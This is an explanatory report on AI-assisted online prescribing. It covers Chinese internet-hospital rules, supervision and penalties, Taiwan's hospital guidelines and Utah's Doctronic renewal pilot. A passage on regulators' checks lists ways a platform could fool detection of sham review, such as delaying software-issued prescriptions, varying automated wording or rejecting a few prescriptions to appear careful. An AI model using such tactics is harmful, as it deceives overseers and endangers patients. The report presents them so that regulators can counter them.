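No supervisor stopped a chat, but this doesn't show that the system made no mistakes, because the supervisor talked to the patient after each chat and corrected any errors. Seeing no stops in 100 patients is also consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3 percent. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, so it did not test the system on some of the patients most likely to need a stop.

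Eight weeks later, the researchers compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the patients' charts. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90 percent of cases and among the top three in 75 percent. Raters who did not know the source found AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally good, but judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's plans were for research only, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

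This design is safer than g-AMIE's because a doctor can interrupt before harm occurs, but riskier because AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before their appointments, which g-AMIE would not do. A Chinese internet hospital would struggle to defend that as mere history-taking. Live supervision also requires a doctor for every interview, so it suits a trial, or the first weeks of a new system, better than a hospital that wants to save doctors' time.

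### Routine cases that never reach a doctor

If an AI handled routine renewals and sent only the difficult ones to a doctor, the savings could be much larger. But a mistaken referral decision could also do much more harm, because a doctor cannot correct a case she never sees.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals and 20 have a new problem that a doctor should assess. If the software refers only 18 of the 20, the other two receive an unsuitable prescription, however skilled the hospital's doctors are. The hospital could make the software refer more cases, but each extra referral reduces the saving that justified the arrangement.

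Vedadi and colleagues report that existing services use parts of this design while keeping more human control. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India. When it cannot answer a question, it forwards it to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes. Polaris, from the American company Hippocratic AI, handles low-risk tasks such as reminding patients to take their medicines.

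None of these examples involves software renewing prescriptions by itself, so they don't show that it can do so safely. Articles 13 and 21 of the 2022 rules would also prohibit an internet hospital from trying it. Software could still sort patients into queues, as long as a doctor saw every patient who received a prescription.

### Safeguards, with and without evidence

A hospital can add safeguards to any of the permitted workflows. Some are required by law or have already been used in clinics, while others are sensible but still need testing in online care.

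| Safeguard | Evidence from clinics | In the 2022 rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping criteria | Used with 100 patients in Boston, but never triggered | Yes, Article 18 |
| Audits of sampled cases | Penda used one before expanding its tool | Quality control required, but no sample size |
| Feedback to clinicians who ignore alerts | Penda's clinicians resolved more alerts after it began | No |
| Required reason for overriding a serious alert | A recommendation here | No |
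| Workload limit | A recommendation here | No |
| Planted test errors | Used in experiments; a recommendation for routine care | No |

**Stopping criteria** work best when they list specific events. Article 18 leaves much of the detail to each hospital, so for an enalapril renewal, a hospital could list swelling of the lips or face, chest pain, pregnancy and a very high blood-pressure reading. Its software could detect any mention of these and alert the doctor at once, but the doctor would still need to ask about them because a patient may not bring them up.

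**Audits** show how well the AI and its users perform on ordinary cases. Before expanding AI Consult, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected uses of the first version and rated the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave a 5 to 64 cases, a 4 to 21 and a 3 to 14, and could not assess one. It rated none of the advice harmful, but with only 99 rated cases, the true rate of harmful advice could still be as high as about 3 percent. Audits should also include cases in which the software raised no alarm, since those can contain errors too.

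**Feedback** was part of an effort at Penda to reduce unresolved alerts. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first, this was 35 to 40 percent both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not, for whom the tool silently recorded the alerts it would have shown. The managers then made the software more reliable, coached clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the feedback contributed. Tracking this measure could also push clinicians to obey bad alerts, so a hospital should use it to find cases to discuss, not to set pay.

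**Requiring a reason** from doctors who reject alerts would help a hospital understand their decisions. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during Penda's rollout after the tool had produced several red alerts. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because Penda did not yet track acknowledgements and the alerts did not always appear reliably. An acknowledgement would have settled that question, and a written reason could also have shown whether the clinician misunderstood the alert or disagreed with it. Hospitals should ask for reasons only when an alert is serious, because doctors who must explain themselves many times a day will soon give the same meaningless answer every time.

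**A workload limit** should allow enough time for good review. At 13.0 minutes a visit, a clinician can see about 37 patients in eight hours without a break, compared with about 29 at 16.4 minutes. A hospital that adds AI checking but still expects 37 visits leaves no time for the checking. The right limit will differ between renewing a blood-pressure prescription and seeing a child with a rash, so a hospital would do better to measure how long careful doctors take than to copy a limit from elsewhere.

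Hospitals can **plant test errors** to check whether reviewers catch mistakes. The hospital creates a fictitious patient, gives the doctor an AI draft with a known error and sees whether she corrects it. If she misses it, the case goes on to the pharmacist, so the hospital can also measure how often pharmacists catch errors that doctors miss.

Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors, doctors catch 30, and pharmacists catch four of the remaining 20. The doctors' catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 74 percent. The pharmacists' rate is 20 percent, with a wider interval of about 6 to 44 percent because they had fewer cases. The hospital would need to combine months of tests before drawing conclusions about its reviewers, and far more before judging any one person.

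Planted errors need their own safeguards. The system must block every test prescription before dispensing, and the hospital must keep fictitious patients out of its real medical records and the data it sends to the provincial supervision platform. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. The tests might also help keep reviewers alert by giving them a reason to look for mistakes.

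### How Taiwan tells hospitals to introduce generative AI

Taiwan's guidelines for hospitals and clinics that use generative AI, *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引*, are a detailed example of how an institution can organise these choices. The Ministry of Health and Welfare issued the non-binding guidelines on 29 May 2026. They cover uses such as drafting records, supporting clinical decisions and communicating with patients, but exclude AI agents that can make decisions and act by themselves. The ministry considers the safety and liability of such agents unsettled. An AI that handled routine prescriptions alone would probably be excluded.

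The guidelines set out nine points in three stages. A hospital in Taipei, for example, might want an LLM to summarise a patient's history and suggest how to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs.

Before introducing generative AI, the hospital puts a person or unit with clinical expertise in charge. This person or unit lists the planned systems and grades the risk of each, considering how reliable it is and how much it could influence treatment. They also check privacy law, the rules on who may practise medicine, and whether the software counts as a medical device. A qualified professional must have final responsibility for anything that involves clinical judgement or patient safety.

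The hospital then tests the system on representative cases against acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. A high-risk system starts in an isolated test environment and moves to one department before expanding. Each step needs "go/no-go" thresholds for continuing or pausing. The guidelines leave the numbers to the hospital. It might, for example, require 300 test summaries without a dangerous omission, which would show with 95 percent confidence that such omissions occur in no more than about 1 percent of summaries.

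The contract must require the supplier to disclose which LLM and version it uses, how it will announce updates, and the model's main limitations. Because a supplier can change the model without changing what the doctor sees on screen, the ministry recommends that hospitals fix the version in use, compare results before and after any update, and prepare a way to return to the previous version (a rollback).

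Once the system is in use, the hospital audits its accuracy and bias. Suggested indicators include the type and frequency of errors, incident reports, the results of users' reviews and how often clinicians edit the output. If the system draws on many sources of data, users should be able to open the original material behind an answer. The hospital must also decide beforehand what will make it limit or suspend the system, and who can order this.

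If doctors edit only 2 percent of the AI's drafts, the AI may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading. If the edit rate drops from 20 to 2 percent in a month without an update to the model, the hospital should suspect that doctors are reviewing less carefully. Planting errors in the drafts could show whether doctors are still reading them, but the guidelines do not suggest this. They also do not limit workloads or require reasons for overriding an alert.

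The guidelines recommend training to keep staff from trusting AI too much and losing skills. The physicians in Pakistan missed planted errors despite 20 hours of training, so a hospital should not rely on training alone. Taiwan's staged testing and rollback plans are more promising because they can limit the damage even when a doctor misses a problem. These measures are still only recommendations, and the guidelines cite no trial showing that hospitals that follow them harm fewer patients.

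### Fifteen years for the record, three for the conversation

China's 2022 rules are more specific about how long to keep records than about what to write in them. Under Article 19, hospitals must treat the medical record of an online consultation as an outpatient record and keep it for at least 15 years. They must keep process records, such as text and picture messages, audio and video, for at least three. The medical record must use the same format as the physical hospital's records and be stored in a shared system, so that the physical hospital can check the quality of online and in-person care together.

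The difference matters most when the chat contains a fact that the doctor did not copy into the medical record. Suppose the woman consults her doctor on 12 October 2026 and mentions the potassium supplement only in the chat. The hospital may delete the chat after 12 October 2029, although it must keep the medical record until at least 12 October 2041. If a dispute arises in 2031, the hospital will still have the prescription but may no longer have evidence that she mentioned the supplement.

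The rules do not state which retention period applies to an AI's suggestion. If the suggestion becomes part of the medical record, the hospital must keep it for 15 years. If it appears only in a chat with the patient, three years may be enough. If it exists only in the software supplier's logs, the hospital may not control it. Article 25 requires the whole online process to leave a traceable record, which arguably includes the AI's part, but it does not mention the model's version, its output or a doctor's reason for rejecting that output.

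Local standards can add detail. The official explanation of Shenzhen's standard for the electronic records of internet consultations, *《互联网诊疗电子病历管理规范》解读*, describes requirements for access rights, data capture, quality control, storage and the sealing of records. Sealing preserves a record in its existing state, which is useful once a patient has complained and someone may want to alter it.

The safest course is to copy every fact that influenced the decision into the medical record and keep the AI's output with it for the full 15 years. Video takes up far more space than text and exposes more of the patient's private life, so a hospital has better reasons to delete it after three years.

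### A record for one renewal

The following invented record shows how this could work for the woman's renewal. The AI displays its suggestion beside a blank prescription form, which the doctor completes herself.

| Field | Entry on 12 October 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and consent | Patient gives her real name and accepts the risks of online care, 09:01 | Required (Articles 9 and 17) |
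| Earlier diagnosis | County hospital record of high blood pressure; doctor confirms that this is a follow-up | Required (Article 18) |
| AI version | Model 4.2, instructions version 17, drug rules of 1 October | Good practice |
| AI input | Patient's answers, home reading of 136/84, potassium test from eight months ago | Good practice |
| AI suggestion | Enalapril 10 mg once daily for 30 days; no interaction found, 09:08 | Good practice |
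| Conversation | Patient tells the doctor that she takes potassium for leg cramps, 09:13 | Required, for at least three years (Article 19) |
| Doctor's change | 14 days instead of 30; stop the supplement; blood test this week | Treatment required in the medical record; comparison with the AI is good practice |
| Doctor's reason | AI's list of medicines omitted the supplement; potassium may be high | Good practice |
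| Prescription | Enalapril 10 mg once daily for 14 days, signed by the consulting physician, 09:18 | Required (Article 21) |
| Pharmacist's decision | Approved and signed after reading the doctor's note, 09:24 | Decision and signature required (2018 review standard); comment is good practice |
| Delivery | Pharmacy releases the tablets, 09:31 | Transfer of the prescription must be traceable (Article 22) |

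A hospital must be able to show that the prescription was issued before the drug was supplied, because Article 21 forbids the reverse. Time stamps are the simplest way to show this, although the law does not require hospitals to record all the times in the table.

The "AI version" entry includes the instructions because changing them can alter the output as much as changing the model. Penda repeatedly adjusted its instructions to reduce unnecessary alerts but kept GPT-4o as the underlying model. A hospital that records only the model's name may be unable to reproduce the advice a doctor saw.

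With only the required fields, the hospital would have a sound prescription and no sign of the AI's mistake. The extra fields show that version 17 of the instructions left out a supplement. The hospital can then search for other patients on ACE inhibitors whom the AI interviewed using the same version, and ask them what else they take. It could not do this if the doctor's reason were a stock phrase such as "reviewed and appropriate", so the form should include a field for the fact that led her to change the suggestion.

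## How do regulators check that a human decided?

The record of the woman's October renewal is on her hospital's system. An inspector checking whether her doctor made the decision did not see the consultation and relies mostly on data the hospital sends. China's 2022 rules require every province to run a platform that collects such data. The data can show who logged in and when each step happened, but they are much weaker evidence that the doctor thought about the case.

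### From the login to the inspector's screen

The checks begin before online treatment starts. Under the National Health Commission's 2022 rules, a hospital must verify the identity and qualifications of everyone who will treat patients online, then upload their details to the provincial supervision platform. A doctor's entry includes an ID number, a photograph, qualifications, place of work, permitted scope of practice and years of clinical experience. The platform connects to the electronic registers of doctors and nurses, so officials can spot an invented doctor or one working outside their registered field.

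The rules do not specify how a doctor must pass the real-name check before a consultation. A face scan would be harder for an assistant to pass on the doctor's behalf than a password, which is easy to share.

Article 25 then requires the whole online process to leave a traceable record, and the hospital must give the provincial platform access to its data. The province should collect only the minimum it needs, concentrating on ten kinds of information:

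- the qualifications of the institution and of its staff
- the specialties it offers and the diseases it treats
- electronic medical records, electronic prescriptions and drug use
- patient ratings, complaints and adverse events

Article 22 adds delivery agreements and the transfer of prescriptions to pharmacies. An inspector could use the data to find a prescription issued without a consultation, but could not tell whether the doctor or software filled in a form.

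When the province finds a problem, it notifies the hospital and its licensing authority, and sets a deadline. The hospital must correct the problem, upload a description of the correction to the platform and report to the licensing authority. If a doctor's registration has lapsed, for example, the hospital can suspend the account and upload proof the same day. A doctor's habit of approving drafts without reading them is harder to correct this way, because the hospital could upload a training certificate without changing the habit.

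### How Fujian and Shanghai apply the rules

Provinces write their own measures under the 2022 rules, and some ask for more evidence. Fujian's health commission told its officials in 2024 to use platform data to check whether doctors had really logged in, been online and taken their consultations. If something looks suspicious, officials must investigate in person.

Fujian also compares each prescription with the consultation record. The platform checks whether a consultation took place, whether the consulting physician issued the prescription and whether the patient needed the drug. It looks for three abuses in particular. In "prescribing to order" (点单开方), the patient names a drug and the doctor prescribes it. In "reverse prescribing" (反向开方), somebody writes the prescription to match a purchase. The third is prescribing more than the treatment requires.

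Hospitals in Fujian must upload consultation data in real time, including messages, audio and video, along with records of prescribing and prescription review. When necessary, officials can also collect the login time, internet address and device of both doctor and patient. A hospital that uses software to help review prescriptions must have a reasonable number of pharmacists to check the results.

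The Fujian measures also extend the ban on AI standing in for a doctor to follow-up contact after treatment (随访), which they name alongside diagnosis and prescribing. A doctor's digital double that calls patients to ask how a new drug is working might therefore break Fujian's rule, even if it never suggests a change. The measures' two-year term ended in February 2026, so the rule still applies only if the province has extended or replaced them.

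Shanghai focuses more on whether the data connection works. Under the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024), an internet hospital must connect to the city's supervision platform before it can be licensed. Officials inspect the hospital within three months of licensing and compare its actual connection with what it promised. The yearly verification of an independent internet hospital's licence also covers data reporting, so a hospital that stops sending data risks losing its licence.

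Shanghai encourages hospitals to identify doctors by face recognition where possible, and requires an electronic signature on every online diagnosis and prescription. If a hospital based outside the city breaks the rules, Shanghai's health authority should notify the hospital's own supervising authority. Online care often crosses provincial borders, and the platform in the patient's province may never receive the hospital's data.

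### The insurer's copy

A health authority's platform depends on the hospital to report honestly, but an insurer can add a partly independent check. Radio Free Asia reported that Hunan's 2025 notice requires internet hospitals to send electronic prescriptions through the province's medical insurance prescription centre.

The insurer then has its own record of the prescription and when it arrived. If a pharmacy claims payment for 60 tablets and the prescription was for 30, the insurer can see the difference. Backdating a prescription after a sale would also be harder, because the company would have to change the centre's record as well as its own. The centre can help stop a patient from using one prescription at two pharmacies.

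But the insurer's copy is no better evidence of medical judgement than the hospital's. If software wrote the prescription and a certified doctor signed it without reading it, both copies will show a valid signature. The check may also miss purchases that insurance does not cover, such as a weight-loss injection that a customer pays for herself, because the insurer receives no claim to examine.

Fujian has tried to bring these sources together. Its internet hospital measures call for health, insurance and drug authorities to share supervision data. Nine provincial bodies, including the police, the high court and the internet regulator, also agreed to coordinate medical enforcement in a 2024 document, *关于加强医疗监督跨部门执法联动工作的实施意见*. Coordination is useful against sham consultations because the health authority may have the consultation record while the drug regulator has the record of the sale.

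### Six software robots in Shanghai

Shanghai's drug regulator scans online pharmacies' public pages rather than relying only on what they send it. Zhuang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *药品网络销售数字化监测模式设计与应用场景*. The city has about 150 officials to supervise 36 third-party platforms and more than 15,000 shops. Before the system existed, officials typed keywords into shopping apps and compared the results with official records by hand.

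Six software robots now do much of this work every day. They open pages as a person would and collect product listings and sellers' licences. Image-recognition software turns pictures of the licences into text. The system then compares the text with official databases and lists of banned products, using rules that experienced inspectors helped write. If the system finds a possible breach, an official checks it and decides whether to refer it to the platform or open a case.

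By December 2025, the system had scanned more than 100,000 product images and the credentials of several thousand sellers. Officials had entered more than 100 leads and dealt with nearly 100. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of illegal selling, because one shop may have hundreds of images and some leads may come from other departments. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for the regulator, and they report no error rate. They acknowledge that some platforms display licences so poorly that the software cannot read them and staff must enter the details by hand.

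In one case, the system found a pharmacy selling Wegovy, a brand of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, on an online platform. Officials inspected the pharmacy, confirmed that the drug was banned from online sale, and imposed a penalty. Zhuang and colleagues do not give the amount.

To check that pharmacists review prescriptions, inspectors need records from inside the company. A listing for enalapril from a licensed pharmacy looks the same whether its pharmacist reads every prescription or none. Selling a banned drug is easier to detect because the listing itself shows the breach. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2022 decree on online drug sales allows inspectors to copy transaction data and question staff, and lets regulators use technical monitoring records as evidence when they impose a penalty.

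In the same article that requires traceable records, the health commission encourages provinces to set rules for judging whether online care is reasonable and to use AI to apply them. Shanghai's measures provide for AI to help analyse whether services are lawful and reasonable. The NMPA (2026) also plans to use AI agents to monitor risks, including in online sales, but says that AI should keep a "supportive role" in drug regulation.

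Regulators can consistently encourage AI in supervision and restrict it in prescribing, provided that an official examines what the software finds. After a false alarm, the hospital has to explain itself and the inspector loses some time, but a wrong prescription can injure a patient before anyone notices. The case for supervision software would be weaker if an authority fined doctors based only on the software's output, because the authority's own review would then be nominal.

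### What a face scan can prove

Each check answers a narrow question, and a hospital can pass all of them without showing that a doctor considered the case.

| Evidence | What it can show | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Face scan at login | The registered doctor opened the session | Somebody else, or software, answered the patients |
| Internet address and device | Where and on what the account was in use | Another person was using the doctor's device |
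| Timestamps | The order of events and how long a case was open | The doctor was doing something else |
| Conversation log | What the account asked and what the patient answered | Software wrote the doctor's messages |
| Electronic signature | The doctor's credentials approved this exact text | The doctor did not read it |
| Insurer's copy | The prescription existed by a certain time | Nobody assessed the patient |

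A doctor could scan her face at 9 a.m. and then work on a hospital ward while an LLM answers patients from her account. Every prescription would have her name and valid signature. Requiring a face scan before each signature would show that she was at the screen, but she could still approve 40 drafts in a row without opening any patient records.

Timestamps have a similar limit, because they cannot confirm that a doctor reviewed a record properly. In the invented record of the woman's renewal, five minutes pass between her mention of the potassium supplement and the doctor's signature. The doctor could have spent that time checking an old blood test or taking a phone call. A very short interval can rule out a proper review, since nobody can read a long record in two seconds.

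The content of the record is better evidence. The woman's doctor cut the supply from 30 days to 14 and ordered a blood test because of something the patient had said. That is hard to explain unless the supplement had been connected with the drug. An LLM could also have made that connection and written the reason, so an inspector might need to ask the doctor about it. A doctor may have handled a renewal properly and still not remember it among hundreds. But if she cannot explain why potassium matters with enalapril, she probably did not write the reason herself.

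### Suspicious patterns and innocent explanations

Mao Xiaoting, an office worker, told City News Service that she bought an asthma inhaler after walking past a smoker at lunch. She answered a few questions from a chatbot, and the inhaler was on its way within minutes. The platform's records might contain a doctor's signature and a pharmacist's approval in the right order, but an inspector would need less direct evidence to find out whether anyone had really considered her case.

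| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription seconds after the consultation opens | No time to assess the patient | The doctor read the file beforehand |
| Many consultations open at once | The doctor may not be answering them | Text patients reply slowly, so one doctor can handle several |
| Identical messages to many patients | Software may be writing them | Doctors save standard safety questions |
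| Prescription always matches the shopping basket | Reverse prescribing | Patients are reordering long-term drugs |
| Account active during the doctor's hospital shift | Somebody else may be using it | The employer allowed the online work |
| Pharmacist almost never rejects anything | Approval without review | The doctors prescribe well, or software stopped the errors earlier |
| Medical record contains facts missing from the conversation | Software or staff may have invented them | The facts came from an earlier hospital record |

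In the Chinese newspaper's 2025 test purchases, one record listed normal kidney function although nobody had asked about it. Supervision software could compare each statement in a medical record with the conversation and the patient's earlier documents. A statement with no source in either is harder to justify than a fast prescription.

If regulators flagged prescriptions by review speed alone, they would get many false alarms. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 online prescriptions get only a nominal review, and that all 200 take less than 30 seconds. If careful doctors also finish 5 percent of their cases in under 30 seconds, another 490 prescriptions would be flagged. Only 200 of the 690 flags, or 29 percent, would be correct.

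A pattern over many cases is more reliable than a single quick case. A careful doctor who finishes 5 percent of cases that quickly would average 10 quick ones in 200. By chance, about 24 in every 1,000 such doctors would have 17 or more, so a limit of 17 would wrongly flag some careful doctors. Chance almost certainly wouldn't explain 60 quick cases, but a doctor with that many might see only stable patients renewing familiar drugs. The authority should therefore compare doctors who do similar work and then read a sample of their cases.

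Companies can also adapt to these tests. If a platform knows that officials look for prescriptions issued in under 30 seconds, it can have its software wait three minutes before sending them. It can also vary the wording of automatic messages, or reject one prescription in 50 so that a doctor appears to be reviewing them. Authorities should keep their exact thresholds secret and compare the hospital's times with those recorded by insurers, pharmacies and couriers.

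Test patients would be harder to fool. An inspector, or an actor working for one, could ask for a drug while mentioning a clear reason not to prescribe it. If a test patient posing as the woman told the doctor that her lips had swollen after taking enalapril and still received a renewal, the inspector would have strong evidence that the consultation had failed. One failure could be an honest mistake, but the same failure from ten doctors on one platform would suggest that nobody was reading the messages. Reporters and researchers have already used test patients on Chinese platforms, though neither the 2022 rules nor the Fujian and Shanghai measures require such tests.

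### What a breach can cost

The mildest sanction is an order to fix the problem. In Fujian, if a hospital does not fix a quality or safety problem in time, the authority should order it to stop using the technology involved, which might remove a faulty AI tool without closing the hospital. Problems found in quality inspections also count towards a bad-practice score, which the authority considers when it verifies the hospital's licence.

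Fines and heavier penalties come from other laws. The decree on online drug sales sets the fines for pharmacies and platforms. For institutions and doctors, local penalty schedules quote the national provisions, including Qinghai's *青海省卫生健康行政处罚裁量权基准* and Shenzhen's *深圳市卫生健康行政处罚自由裁量权基准（第二版）*.

| Breach | Who is liable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to ensure that a prescription is genuine, or to review it properly | Online pharmacy | 30,000–50,000 yuan, or 50,000–100,000 if serious |
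| Failing to check who supplies electronic prescriptions | Platform | 50,000–100,000 yuan, or 100,000–200,000 if harm results |
| Using an unqualified person to provide care | Medical institution | Correction order and an optional fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan; loss of licence or an order to stop practising if serious |
| Lending a medical institution's licence | Medical institution | 5–15 times the illegal gains; loss of licence if serious |
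| Lending a doctor's practising certificate | Doctor | 2–5 times the illegal gains; loss of certificate if serious |
| Failing to inform a patient or obtain consent as required | Doctor | Warning; suspension for 6–12 months or loss of certificate if serious |

For both kinds of lending, authorities treat gains below 10,000 yuan as 10,000 yuan. A doctor who rented out a certificate for 3,000 yuan would therefore face a fine of at least 20,000 yuan.

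None of these penalties was written for AI, and some are hard to apply to it. A hospital that lets an unqualified assistant treat patients from a doctor's account is using an unqualified person, but if an LLM treats them, the hospital could argue that software is not a person. A doctor who sells a company the use of her account may in effect be lending it her certificate, though her lawyer could reply that she never handed over the certificate itself.

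A charge of failing to examine the patient may fit nominal review better. *卫生健康行政处罚裁量基准（2023 版）*, a 2023 schedule of health penalties, covers doctors who sign documents certifying a diagnosis or treatment without personally examining the patient. It is uncertain whether a prescription counts as such a document. If it does, the authority would need to prove only that the doctor signed without examining the patient, not that software wrote the prescription.

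The decree on online drug sales has a similar gap. It sets no fine for breaking Article 10, which reserves prescription review for qualified staff. But it sets one for breaking Article 9, which requires online pharmacies to review prescriptions strictly under the relevant rules. An inspector who found AI reviewing prescriptions alone would therefore have a clearer basis for a fine under Article 9.

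These fines may do little to deter a large seller. If a pharmacy earned 20 yuan from each drug sold after a sham review, 5,000 sales would cover the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan. An authority could fine it more than once or confiscate its gains under another law, but the threat of suspension or loss of its licence is probably a stronger deterrent. Under the May 2026 guidelines, platforms should also suspend retailers that commit serious breaches. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported that an NMPA official did not specify how long a suspension would last.

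The authority that handles a case depends on where the breach happened. Under the National Health Commission's 2025 penalty procedure, that can include the places where the act began, was carried out and ended. If a doctor in Chengdu treats a patient in Hunan through an internet hospital in Fujian, authorities in more than one province might have jurisdiction.

### Few published penalties, and little about AI

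Clear published cases of Chinese authorities punishing someone for an AI-generated prescription are hard to find, but other cases show how officials punish related breaches.

In February 2024, the Yutian County Health Commission in Xinjiang fined a small clinic 10,000 yuan, the lowest fine available. A worker who could not produce a doctor's qualification had diagnosed a patient with a respiratory infection and chronic gastritis and given an infusion. The case involved a physical clinic and no AI, but an internet hospital that let an assistant pose as a doctor could face the same charge.

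Routine enforcement has concentrated on other problems. *2024年第四季度浙江省卫健系统行政处罚汇总*, a tally of health penalties in Zhejiang, counts 219 in the last quarter of 2024. At least 79 involved hospitals or clinics, most often for problems with disinfection and medical waste. Two hospitals in Wenzhou paid fines of 14,000 and 12,000 yuan for failing to complete medical records properly. An internet hospital whose records omitted what a patient had said might face a similar charge.

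The biggest recent case involving doctors online was about marketing. In August 2026, the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine announced that 27 doctors at 22 medical institutions had improperly recommended the same prescription drug, the herbal Paidu Qingzhi granules, in videos presented as health education. Regulators had the videos taken down and ordered the institutions to check their staff's accounts. Provincial authorities were handling the individual cases, and the notice listed no fines.

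Drug regulators inspect online platforms more systematically. In 2024, they made 898 checks of third-party drug platforms and found 75 companies in breach, according to national figures cited by Zhuang and colleagues. The figures do not show how many breaches involved prescriptions or AI.

The shortage of AI cases is weak evidence that hospitals and pharmacies obey the ban, because reporters obtained near-instant prescriptions that software may have written. Outsiders may also miss enforcement that does happen, since penalty decisions are spread across many local websites and some hide the offender's name. An authority that caught software prescribing would have to charge the hospital or doctor under another law, so its published decision might not mention AI.

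## Where do other countries draw the line?

In China, software may not renew the woman's enalapril by itself. The US state of Utah has agreed to let Doctronic, a New York start-up, try using AI to renew about 190 drugs, including enalapril. Doctors review every renewal at first, but are due to move in stages to reviewing only a small sample. So far, a doctor has approved every renewal. India bars AI from prescribing, in wording close to China's. The European Union requires that humans be able to control medical AI, but lets member states decide who may prescribe.

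### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah law still reserves prescribing for licensed people, but in 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. Lawyers call this a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

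The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the division promises not to treat this as unlawful practice.

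A second waiver protects clinicians. Each renewal must name a prescriber, and the division will not discipline a clinician merely for being named, provided the clinician relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. In China this arrangement would breach the doctor's duty to treat patients personally, but Utah permits it as part of the experiment.

The agreement ran for 12 months, to 24 October 2026, and allows one extension of up to 12 more months. It is unclear whether the state has granted one.

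### Renewing enalapril in Utah

If the woman lived in Salt Lake City, she would open a free account, prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The AI would compare the label with data from Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it found a newer prescription with a different dose, it would pass her case to a doctor.

Otherwise, it would ask why she takes enalapril, whether the drug is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent blood tests. It would also ask about allergies and other medicines, including supplements, so she could mention the potassium. If her answers fitted the guidelines, the AI would recommend another 30, 60 or 90 days at the same dose. Conflicting information or a possible complication, such as swollen lips, should send the case to a doctor. She could ask for a doctor at any point, and so could the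 pharmacist, who would see that the renewal came from an AI. Doctronic charged four dollars per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. Its drug list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but this exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and metformin, for diabetes. The memo names thyroid tests, and kidney tests for patients on metformin, among the useful results found in a full medical record but not in Surescripts. Doctors also check potassium and kidney function in patients on enalapril.

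Both sources lack some information. Drug Topics (2026) quoted the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a drug closely related to enalapril, but Doctronic cannot.

### From every renewal to one in ten

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
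| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10 percent |

Two press accounts of these phases differ, and the signed agreement supports neither. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that sampling would begin in phase two.

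Doctronic must report how often its AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no threshold for either rate. The state decides whether the results justify the next phase.

Fierce Healthcare found that Utah's programme was still in phase one after seven months. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each recommendation before it reached a pharmacy. Headlines about an AI that prescribes without a doctor therefore describe what Utah may permit later.

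Phase one resembles the one-click approval that Chinese rules leave in doubt, except that the Utah doctor need not speak to the patient.

### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. This table scales the percentages to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
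| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

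The higher figure is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. Their opinions could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the other 91 percent, they might have disagreed with the AI in some of those cases.

Both figures also depend on what the AI asked. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to find out about a potassium supplement, the file would show no problem and the doctor would probably agree with the AI. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

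The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the state's medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements reflect normal differences between doctors, though it does not rule out errors that every reviewer missed.

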